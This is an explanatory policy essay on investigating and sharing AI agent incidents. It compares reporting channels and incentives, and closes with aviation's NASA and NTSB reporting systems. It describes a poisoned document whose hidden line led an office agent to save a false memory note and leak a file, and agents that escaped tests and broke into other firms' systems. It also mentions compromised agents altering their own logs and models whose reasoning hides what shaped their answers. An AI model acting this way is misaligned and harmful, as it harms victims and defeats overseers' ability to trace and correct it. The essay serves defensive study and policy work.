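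If the building firm had used OpenClaw, an investigator in April could probably still have found the false note and the moment the agent saved it. But the runtime logs, which can show what tools the agent had on a given day, would no longer have existed. When one agent delegates a task to another, the instruction appears in the second agent's transcript as a user's message, so a hurried investigator might blame an employee for a request that came from an agent.

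### Behaviour that varies between runs

Giving the agent the ordering guide again may not reproduce the incident. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even when they fixed every variable under their control. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

Some of the traces an agent leaves can differ between runs because the model's output is partly random, the context changes as memories and files accumulate, and outside services may respond differently each time. Traces that ordinary program code creates, such as configuration files, stayed the same across runs.

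The hidden line in the guide could still have caused the incident even if the agent ignored it on a second reading. An investigator would have to repeat the test many times and report how often the agent saved the note. To make this possible, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the model version and settings, and to offer investigators secure access to the system when an incident is serious enough.

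The model's reasoning can't fill the gap on its own. Gruber and Hilgert found that the makers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning. They also cite research in which models often failed to mention what had shaped their answers. The reasoning field is worth having, but an investigator should check it against the tool calls.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

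The building firm knows whose agent leaked the file, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. The delegation chain would not have helped, because the agent's operator holds that record. The victim sees only the traces on its own systems, such as network addresses and accounts, and an intruding agent may have stolen the accounts.

The field for authentication tokens is more useful for matching reports. OpenAI made the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. If both sides reported which credentials an agent had used, and when, a central body could match the two reports. The reports should not contain working credentials, since anyone who obtained a report could use them. A fingerprint, meaning a code computed from the credential that cannot be turned back into it, would be enough for matching.

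Giving each agent its own identity would make its actions easier to separate from those of employees inside a company, but would do less to identify an agent that breaks out and uses other people's accounts. Pustozerova and colleagues regard tracing a cause through delegation and tokens as an unsolved problem. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also recommends more reliable attribution of agents.

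### How long to keep the trace

Nobody looked for the building firm's evidence until it was five weeks old. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Under a 30-day policy, the model provider would have deleted the exchange of 2 March on 1 April. On 10 April it would still have had a record of the leak but not of the poisoning. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data stored.

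The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers of those systems.

This minimum would not have helped the building firm in 2026. An amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The high-risk category includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, so an agent that files documents and answers suppliers would probably fall outside it anyway.

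Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker can build up a compromise gradually and that the logs may expire before anyone recognises it. If the attacker in the example had waited until October to use the false note, the firm could lawfully have deleted the evidence in September.

The law also leaves the contents of the logs fairly open and does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss failures in how people and AI systems divide their work, such as unclear roles or a reviewer who does not really check the work.

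Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would put private data at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks. This is sensible, but an extension cannot recover data the company has already deleted. For agents with lasting memory, operators could keep the history of memory changes longer than the rest of the trace. This history takes up little space, and in the building firm's case it contained the cause. GovAI wants regulators to specify what developers of the most advanced models must preserve. SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange for agent incidents, has its own list, as does American federal guidance.

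### Private data and attacks on the report

A full trace of an office agent contains employees' messages, customers' details and the firm's documents. It may also expose the developer's standing instructions and the design of its safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data makes an incident harder to trace. Removing names may not protect people's privacy, since attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data.

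Ezell and colleagues propose that operators include redacted logs in the report and give the full logs only to investigators who ask for them. The building firm could leave out its prices and employees' names, but it would have to include the route from document to memory to email, which is the part other firms need.

For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues prefer fixed categories to narrative text. Each category should be broad enough to contain a fair number of incidents, because a rare combination of categories can identify the company. But if the categories are too broad, other operators learn nothing from them. The label "data leak by email" would protect the building firm, but operators would need a label like "outside document altered agent memory" to know what to check.

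Reports can also attract attackers. Someone who wants a company's secrets might cause an incident on purpose, expecting the company to disclose them in its report. Even if the reporting body publishes only totals, a competitor could submit carefully designed false reports and combine them with the published figures to work out details of a rival's incident.

An attacker who knows which fields the operator records can design an attack that leaves no trace in them. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing OpenClaw's runtime log with the transcript. If a tool call appears only in the runtime log, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. This check works for only a day, after which the runtime log disappears. Logs that reveal any alteration would be better protection, but Wang and colleagues found few agent systems that reported having them.

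The evidence in a report may be dangerous for an AI agent to read. The building firm's report includes a copy of the poisoned guide with the hidden line still in it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on AI agents to read their transcripts, and a body that receives many reports would probably do the same. An agent that analyses the building firm's report could follow the hidden line, as the office agent did. The reporting body would need to keep that agent away from other companies' reports and give it no means of sending anything out.

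## Why the lessons stay inside companies

A company that has kept a good trace and found the cause of an incident still has to tell somebody outside, and it has many places to report to. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts roughly a hundred organisations that collect related data, including about 23 in incident reporting and 19 information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in one industry warn each other about cyberattacks. Yet each of the best-known channels for AI breaks down at some point before the lesson reaches other companies that could have the same failure.

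| Channel | Who supplies reports | Information about causes | Who receives the lesson | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone; mostly press stories | Labels on some entries | Everyone | No |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News media | Little | Everyone | No |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone, including the company involved | Technical details | Trusted contributors | None published |
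| CVE list | Researchers and software makers | The flaw, but not the incident | Everyone | Depends on the software maker |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Its six members | Unpublished | Its six members | Forum says members have made improvements |
| Proposed federal AI centre | Not known to be open | – | – | – |

### Databases that rely on the press

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Most reports are news stories, and several can cover the same incident. In September 2026 its front page showed a prosecutor's press release and stories from Australian, Swiss and American news outlets. One entry, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, relied on a local television story from October 2022.

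Another September entry concerns an AI scribe that added a false claim about drug use to a patient's medical record. Journalists can discover an error like this, but they can seldom find out why it happened. The database has a classification scheme for technical causes, which labels each cause as "known" or "potential". But Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied this scheme, or any of the others the database hosts, to all of its entries.

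The OECD's monitor has the same weakness on a larger scale. It scans the news, mostly automatically, and added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) cites an almost 50% rise in incidents between April and October of that year. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, more people used it or more journalists wrote about it. McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, wants to measure harm relative to use. Self-driving cars, for example, can become safer per mile while more are on the road.

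*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a federal reporting hub, suggests that the two databases contain only a small fraction of all incidents and are better suited to holding companies publicly accountable than to government analysis. That seems right for agents too. The press revealed Google's break-ins four months after they happened, and a security team that reads the news would have gained nothing from a database entry a week later. The databases are more useful to researchers looking for patterns over several years.

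### Catalogues of attacks and flaws

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, comes closer to providing a mechanism for shared learning. It opened an AI incident-sharing site in September 2024. Anyone can submit a report of an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports (MITRE, 2024). This gives companies a reason to contribute, since a submission can get them access to others' reports.

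The form follows a standard format for data about cyber threats. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the affected system and users, the attacker and the means of detection as important to share. This works well when somebody has hijacked an agent, but a developer whose agent broke into someone else's server unprompted would have nothing to enter under "attacker".

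It is hard to tell how much companies use the site. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to speed up the sharing of anonymised incidents during 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new attack techniques and 20 new case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but gives no number for incidents shared. MITRE could publish a total without breaching confidentiality, so the omission is weak evidence that the total is small.

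MITRE can analyse agent incidents quickly when it has reports of them. In February 2026, it published an investigation of the OpenClaw assistant, matching incidents reported by the AI security community to known attack techniques and countermeasures (MITRE, 2026).

MITRE also runs the CVE list for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The list gives every publicly disclosed software vulnerability a number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Its record contains the product's name, a one-sentence description of the flaw and a severity score.

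The record does not describe what happened inside Copilot, and it has no field for the text the model received or for the model's reasoning. A company building a different email assistant could learn from the record that Copilot had a serious flaw, but not which design to avoid. It would learn far more from Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak and published its own description of the attack.

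A CVE number also depends on people agreeing that a flaw exists. Colter and colleagues describe attackers who spent seven months stealing data and computing power through Ray, a program for running AI workloads. Security scans missed the weakness because people still disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Agent incidents will often raise the same question, and some involve no product flaw at all. The CVE list can record a flaw like the one OpenAI reported to JFrog in July 2026, but not OpenAI's decision to restart its tests the next day.

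The government's newest clearinghouse has the same limit. Gold Eagle, which the White House set up in 2026, collects software vulnerabilities that AI tools have found, removes duplicates and helps get them fixed. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, says companies should keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

When an outsider reports a problem to one company, the others usually do not hear about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients rarely share reports with others who need them. The same attack often works on several companies' models. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen of them could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The system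 that paper describes turns a single form into a report for every affected developer and database, but in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also relies on someone choosing to report, so it does not help when a company prefers to keep quiet.

### Exchanges for members

The Frontier Model Forum set up its exchange in March 2025, when its members signed a voluntary agreement. The agreement lets them share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to gain access to or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The Forum describes the first year's results as "promising" and says that members have made concrete improvements, but it gives no examples of the improvements and no count of what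 members shared.

An agent that escapes from a test could fit under dangerous capabilities, which include "model autonomy". The incidents of 2026 were therefore a reasonable test of the exchange. Models from four of its six members broke into other organisations' systems. A warning from OpenAI on 5 July could have prompted the others to check their own tests, but Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's statement of 21 July. Members may have exchanged undisclosed warnings, but the only documented case of one developer learning from another came through a public announcement.

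The exchange is also limited by its membership, which includes neither Hugging Face nor the testing company Irregular. The Forum wants to admit more AI developers and explore sharing with governments.

The American government has proposed a broader exchange. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with two other federal bodies. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No public announcement since then shows that the centre has opened. (A private group advertised the launch of its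 own "AI-ISAC" in October 2025, but it appears to have no connection with the federal plan.)

Political attention may have moved elsewhere. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force. On 12 November 2026 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Such reports would come from the victims of attacks. EconoTimes says the task force also discussed standards for AI developers, but it is not clear whether these would include reporting failures of their own agents.

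Some people in the industry doubt that the country needs a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one more tool for attackers, like phishing, which has no ISAC of its own, and that the existing centres already discuss AI threats. Companies in CISA's cyber defence partnership can also voluntarily share incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, following a playbook from CISA (2025).

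IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument is reasonable where criminals use AI. It is less convincing where agents cause harm on their own, because existing ISACs know how to circulate intelligence about an attacker, while a developer in OpenAI's position would need to explain what went wrong in its own test. A new centre would not solve this problem either if it handled only threats, as the Action Plan describes.

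### What a company risks by reporting

Experts think sharing matters. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and other organisations to rank possible improvements in AI security, and they placed sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work at Irregular, whose customers later had incidents that such sharing might have prevented.

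Reporting an incident can help the industry but harm the company that reports it, most obviously by exposing it to a lawsuit. McGregor calls this the "duality of safety data and product liability": a list of accidents helps engineers improve a product, but it can also help a claimant prove that the company knew the product was dangerous.

People disagree about how reporting affects this risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that an incident database could open the way to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, argued that a database would reduce the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents could show that it had acted reasonably. Her argument works best for companies that read other companies' reports. A company that files a report benefits less, because it has described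 its own failure and could have read the other reports without filing one.

The Department of Homeland Security used to run a council where companies could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council's replacement lacks those protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

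Competition law particularly worries AI developers because there are so few of them. Rivals who exchange details of their products can raise suspicion that they are coordinating in other ways. If a warning led four developers to delay similar products, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to the delay. The Frontier Model Forum had to design its information exchange to comply with antitrust law. The 2015 American law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection, but it covers cyber threats and defences, so it might not protect a developer's account of its own badly run test.

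Rivals may also learn from a useful report, for example how a company tests its models, and attackers may learn which weakness to look for elsewhere. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, counters that when companies hide a breach, only the hackers know about it. His argument holds if hackers caused the breach. But if an agent broke out by itself, there may be no hacker who knows, and a detailed public report could give attackers new information.

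Publishing an incident can also damage a company's reputation. Customers may judge a developer that publishes an incident to be less safe than one that publishes nothing, even though the second may have had the same incident and kept quiet, or never looked for one. McGregor argues that secrecy hurts careful companies too, because without good government statistics the public will blame the whole industry for harm done by its least responsible member. This gives each company a reason to want everyone to report, but only a weak reason to report first.

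### The price of speaking up

The company that reports an incident pays for the report, but other companies get most of the benefit. An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the gap can be.

Suppose an AI developer discovers that its agent escaped from a test because of a common configuration mistake. Publishing the lesson would cost the developer $5 million in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. Twenty other firms each have a 10% chance of making the same mistake and losing $4 million. The lesson would prevent this, saving them an average of $400,000 each, or $8 million in total. Publication would leave the twenty-one firms $3 million better off as a group, but the developer stays silent because it would bear the whole cost.

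If each of the other twenty paid 300,000 for the lesson, they would raise 6 million, cover the developer's costs and still come out ahead. But they don't know the lesson exists, can't judge its value before hearing it, and would each prefer the others to pay.

Even if firms agreed to share their lessons, each would have a financial reason to withhold its own. If all twenty-one firms had a different lesson of the same value and published it, each would pay 5 million and gain 8 million from the others, leaving them all better off than if none published. But a firm that read the other twenty lessons and kept its own secret would save the 5 million and still gain the 8 million.

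Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed this problem for computer security in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, a firm spends money on security until another dollar of spending would prevent only a dollar of losses. When firms share information, each can reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing can benefit all of them. But each firm also cuts its spending, so overall security may rise or fall. Without some incentive to keep sharing, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending and withholds its own information.

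Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They modelled two competing firms that choose how much to spend on security technology, how much security information to share and what prices to charge. In this model, sharing and spending reinforce each other, so a firm that shares more also has reason to spend more. Sharing is worth more to large firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes.

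That last result depends on security attracting customers and supporting the prices that both firms can charge. The largest AI developers are big and sell similar products, so on this model they should gain a lot from sharing information. However, the model concerns information about weaknesses and how to fix them, which improves both firms' products. A report that one developer's agent broke into a hospital's systems could instead send that developer's customers to a competitor.

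### Changing the sum

A government or an industry body can change the developer's calculation in several ways. To compare them, suppose there is a 25% chance that the incident will come out even if the developer says nothing, and that exposure would cost it the same 5 million as publication. Silence then has an expected cost of 1.25 million. Suppose also that lawsuits account for 3 million of the 5 million.

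| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $5m | $1.25m | Stays silent |
| Fine of $16m for silence | $5m | $5.25m | Reports |
| Safe harbour from lawsuits | $2m | $1.25m | Stays silent |
| Safe harbour and fine of $4m | $2m | $2.25m | Reports |
| Members-only exchange | $2.25m | $1.25m | Stays silent |
| Exchange that expels members caught staying silent | $2.25m | $2.25m | Could go either way |

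A fine works only if it is large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. In the example, it has to exceed 15 million. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, the fine would have to exceed 95 million, while about 600,000 would be enough if the chance were 90%. In July 2026, OpenAI's chance of discovery was probably near the top of this range, since its victim was already investigating, and Anthropic's was probably nearer the bottom.

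Fines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that has to report every incident it knows about may decide not to search its old test runs the way Anthropic did. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting to 2 million, but that is still more than the 1.25 million cost of staying silent, because the developer still loses customers and staff time. It also reduces the fine needed to make the developer report, from just over 15 million to just over 3 million. American aviation also combines penalties with a safe harbour, giving pilots some immunity when they report their own errors.

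A safe harbour that blocks victims' claims may protect the developer at their expense. Part of the 3 million in lawsuits would have gone to people the agent harmed, and they would bear that loss instead. A narrower safe harbour could bar the use of the report in court but let victims sue with other evidence. This would be fairer, but it would save the developer less.

For the members-only exchange, suppose that the developer and ten of the other twenty firms join, and that a confidential report costs 1 million. The table gives a total of 2.25 million because the incident may still become public by another route. If every member has one lesson to offer, the developer gains 4 million from the other ten. This gives it a strong reason to join but no reason to contribute, since it can receive the other members' lessons without sharing its own.

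The exchange can threaten to expel members that withhold incidents, but only if it discovers that they have done so. If the chance of discovery is 25% and expulsion would cost a member 4 million, the expected loss from withholding is 1 million, the same as the cost of reporting. An exchange might work better if its members met often and trusted one another, or if they audited each other. Even then, ten of the twenty firms at risk would hear nothing about the incidents, and these might be the smaller firms with the weakest security.

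These calculations leave out cases where a company loses little by reporting. A company benefits directly from telling a supplier about a fault that the supplier can fix. OpenAI notified JFrog and Anthropic notified Irregular, both within days. Disclosure also does a company less harm once a competitor has gone first. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, when readers already knew that such incidents could happen at a leading developer. A scheme might therefore ask all developers to search for the same kind of incident and publish on the same day, so that nobody has to go first.

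### Attackers and mistakes

Companies share some information without the threat of a fine. CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which compete in the security market, both contributed to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, as did several large banks. Anthropic investigates people who misuse its models for hacking, and published a year's findings in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Some of those findings also went into the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to SC Media, Anthropic has promised federal officials advance access to its reports on AI-enabled threats. The backers of SAFE, the proposed industry exchange, report little resistance from companies, even though the exchange offers no safe harbour.

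This is evidence against the idea that fear of lawyers and rivals makes sharing impossible. But most of it concerns information about attackers, which companies have much less to lose by sharing. A company that publishes a criminal group's methods shows customers that it can catch criminals. The blame falls on the attackers, and the company can expect useful warnings in return because the same group will probably attack its competitors. In the example, the cost of reporting might fall from $5 million to a few thousand dollars of staff time, and the developer would hardly need an incentive.

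News of a company's own mistake harms its image and can become evidence in court. McGregor similarly describes AI security as "commercially simpler" because companies already work together on it, while accidents and malfunctions are politically difficult because of liability. A long record of sharing threat data is therefore weak evidence that companies will report their own failures. Their support for SAFE is also an imprecise guide, since a company can welcome an exchange before it has anything embarrassing to report.

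Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence that a company will sometimes accept the cost of admitting a mistake, though it followed a rival's announcement.

A voluntary exchange for agent incidents would probably receive reports of hijacked agents first, since a company whose agent was hijacked can present itself as a victim. It would receive fewer reports of agents that broke into other systems unprompted. The exchange could check for this bias by publishing how many of its reports concern the reporting company's own errors. If nearly all of them describe outside attackers, the exchange is collecting threat intelligence, and developers are still not sharing their own failures.

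## Aviation: a confidential channel beside a compulsory one

Pilots in the United States routinely report their own mistakes to an outside body, something AI developers have seldom done. The crash of TWA flight 514 led to the system the pilots use.

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so the flight diverted to Dulles Airport in Virginia. It was 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12. The captain thought this allowed him to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The plane hit a mountain in cloud, and all 92 people on board died.

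The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the accident. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) says another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. That crew told their employer through an anonymous reporting scheme the airline had started in January. The NTSB did not name the airline, but the Wikipedia article *TWA Flight 514* identifies it as United. *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, adds that the United crew had good weather and could see the mountain.

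The airline shared the warning with its own pilots and also contacted the Dulles control tower, which belonged to the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The usual account, repeated in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), leaves out the tower and has the airline sharing the warning only with its pilots. After contacting the tower, the airline believed that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 nautical miles out and watch flights on radar when they had time. It then asked several of its pilots to read the approach chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA.

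The Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the words "cleared for the approach". The FAA knew about the confusion for several years without acting, and the NTSB listed this failure as a contributing factor. Flight 514 might have been saved if the first airline's notice to its crews had also reached TWA's crews. But no reporting system can help much if the regulator doesn't act on the problems it knows about.

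### Why the reports went to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In spring 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme and offered to waive some penalties for those who used it.

Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to the FAA's earlier work on near-collisions. People who had contributed data believed that the FAA had manipulated it or left it out. The FAA had also run a near-miss scheme from 1968 to 1971 that promised immunity, but the agency withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports almost stopped, and the FAA abandoned the scheme.

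The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA had researchers who studied human error in flight, and it had no power to punish anyone. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA made changes such as removing airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

The number of reports rose about tenfold under NASA, which Eisenbraun treats as support for immunity. The rise is better evidence that the choice of recipient matters, because the FAA's own programme had already offered to waive penalties. The collapse of the earlier near-miss scheme is stronger evidence about immunity. Reynard, the director of ASRS, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a scheme could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but not without a promise to keep its reports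 out of enforcement cases.

### How a report travels

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, once flew through the corner of some controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. He tells the story in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Under the current rules, which appear in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report like his would go through these steps:

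1. The pilot sends NASA a form, online or by post. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms, and anyone else may report too. To qualify for the waiver of penalties, the pilot must file within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.
2. NASA screens the report for crimes and accidents. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.
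3. An analyst reads the report and may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, and both active and retired pilots, for this work.
4. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy, so only the pilot can prove that he filed.
5. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The analyst also records what contributed to the event and what stopped it from becoming an accident.
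6. If the report reveals a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it. NASA also publishes selected reports in a database and a monthly newsletter.

Eisenbraun describes an early success in which a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night descended to 3,500 feet with a controller's permission, then began to worry about the mountains. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The hazard was much like the one that destroyed flight 514, but the FAA corrected it before it caused a crash.

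The immunity has two parts. First, the FAA may not use a report to NASA in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Second, the FAA waives the penalty for some violations that it learns about from other sources. If a controller had seen Accascina's plane on radar and told the FAA, it could still have recorded a violation, but it would not have fined him or suspended his licence, provided he met the conditions.

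| What the reporter did | Does NASA keep the name secret? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule by mistake and filed within ten days | Yes | Yes, unless the FAA found another violation in the previous five years |
| Broke a rule by mistake and filed later | Yes | No |
| Broke a rule deliberately, but committed no crime | Yes | No |
| Showed a lack of qualification or competence | Yes | No |
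| Had an accident | No | No |
| Committed a crime | No | No |

Until 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an event. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, complained that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA completed 324. He said at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond wanted to abolish the waiver, but pilots' groups and members of Congress objected. Under the eventual compromise, it covers only the person who files.

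Reporting to ASRS increased after the waiver was narrowed. The scheme received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and about 38,000 a year by the early 2000s, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

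NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. Billings recorded at the time that it issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter, or about one for every 11. Many of today's reports presumably describe familiar problems, and some pilots may file mainly to protect themselves. A large AI scheme would need enough expert staff to find the few reports that require an urgent warning.

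### The compulsory side

A pilot cannot use ASRS to avoid reporting a crash. An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB of certain serious incidents and of any accident, which roughly means an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The NTSB's chair explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that Congress has charged the agency with establishing the facts and the probable cause.

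| | ASRS | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | The aircraft's operator, by law |
| Events | Hazards, mistakes and near misses | Accidents and certain serious incidents |
| Does anyone check the account? | No | Yes, through an independent investigation |
| Results | Alerts, a newsletter and a database | A finding of probable cause, and recommendations |
| Power to order changes | None | None |

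Reynard explains that accident investigations miss information because accidents are rare, the pilots often die, and a survivor who admits a mistake may face a ruinous lawsuit. Near misses are more common, and the pilot survives to explain what went wrong. But ASRS analysts aren't allowed to check that explanation with anyone else, while NTSB investigators can compare a pilot's account with cockpit recordings, flight data and the wreckage.

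Compulsory accident reporting came before ASRS. The NTSB's investigation of flight 514 uncovered the earlier near miss, which showed the need for a voluntary channel. The crash thus led to a voluntary scheme that has lasted fifty years, whereas people often expect voluntary schemes to come first and binding rules to follow a public failure. Reynard traces incident reporting back to the early 1940s, but he writes that it disappointed because people hesitated to confess to an authority that could punish them.

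This order makes sense. The government can easily enforce a duty to report an airliner crash because a crash is hard to hide. Often only the crew knows about a near miss, so a law requiring them to report it would catch few of those who kept quiet. The two channels mostly cover different events, and a report to NASA does not replace any report the law requires.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a similar combination for AI, with compulsory, voluntary and public reporting used together because each has gaps on its own. It also recommends an independent board to investigate significant incidents.

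### The warnings before the Washington collision

Voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens. People choose whether to file, and NASA does not verify what they write, as its *ASRS Database Online* states. Controllers filed 44.5% of the reports in a 1979 analysis but 3% in February 2026. The drop does not mean that they make fewer mistakes, because controllers have since gained a separate reporting programme, and the FAA's waiver for ASRS reports does not apply to controllers covered by that programme.

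A more serious limit is that a known hazard may go uncorrected. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter's crew had told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear. They had missed part of his instructions because of a blocked radio transmission, the same kind of fault that misled Accascina.

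FLYING, an aviation magazine, reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial planes at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about a dozen a day. The figure depends on how close two aircraft must come to count as a near miss, and the NTSB has since asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition and publish a database of such encounters. Still, that many close encounters at one airport were a warning that should have prompted a review of the helicopter routes.

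The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists among the causes that the FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. FedScoop quotes the NTSB's finding that the FAA's air traffic organisation had "multiple opportunities" to identify the danger. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the route whenever planes were using the nearby runway.

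Poor reporting and data sharing also contributed. The NTSB found that the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations did not share data effectively. It recommended that the FAA notify the people involved in a near-collision while the data still exists, and that the Army ask its helicopter pilots what stops them from using reporting systems. More reports might have helped, but the FAA already had enough information to act.

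In 1979 Bond argued that losing ASRS would not matter much because the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. The Washington collision is a good reason to doubt this, since a regulator can know about a problem for years without fixing it. A confidential reporting system can't force the regulator to act. Connell writes that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action because people who suspect it of bias may stop reporting. In ASRS's first quarter, NASA received responses to 108 of its 130 alerts, and recipients were taking action on 70.

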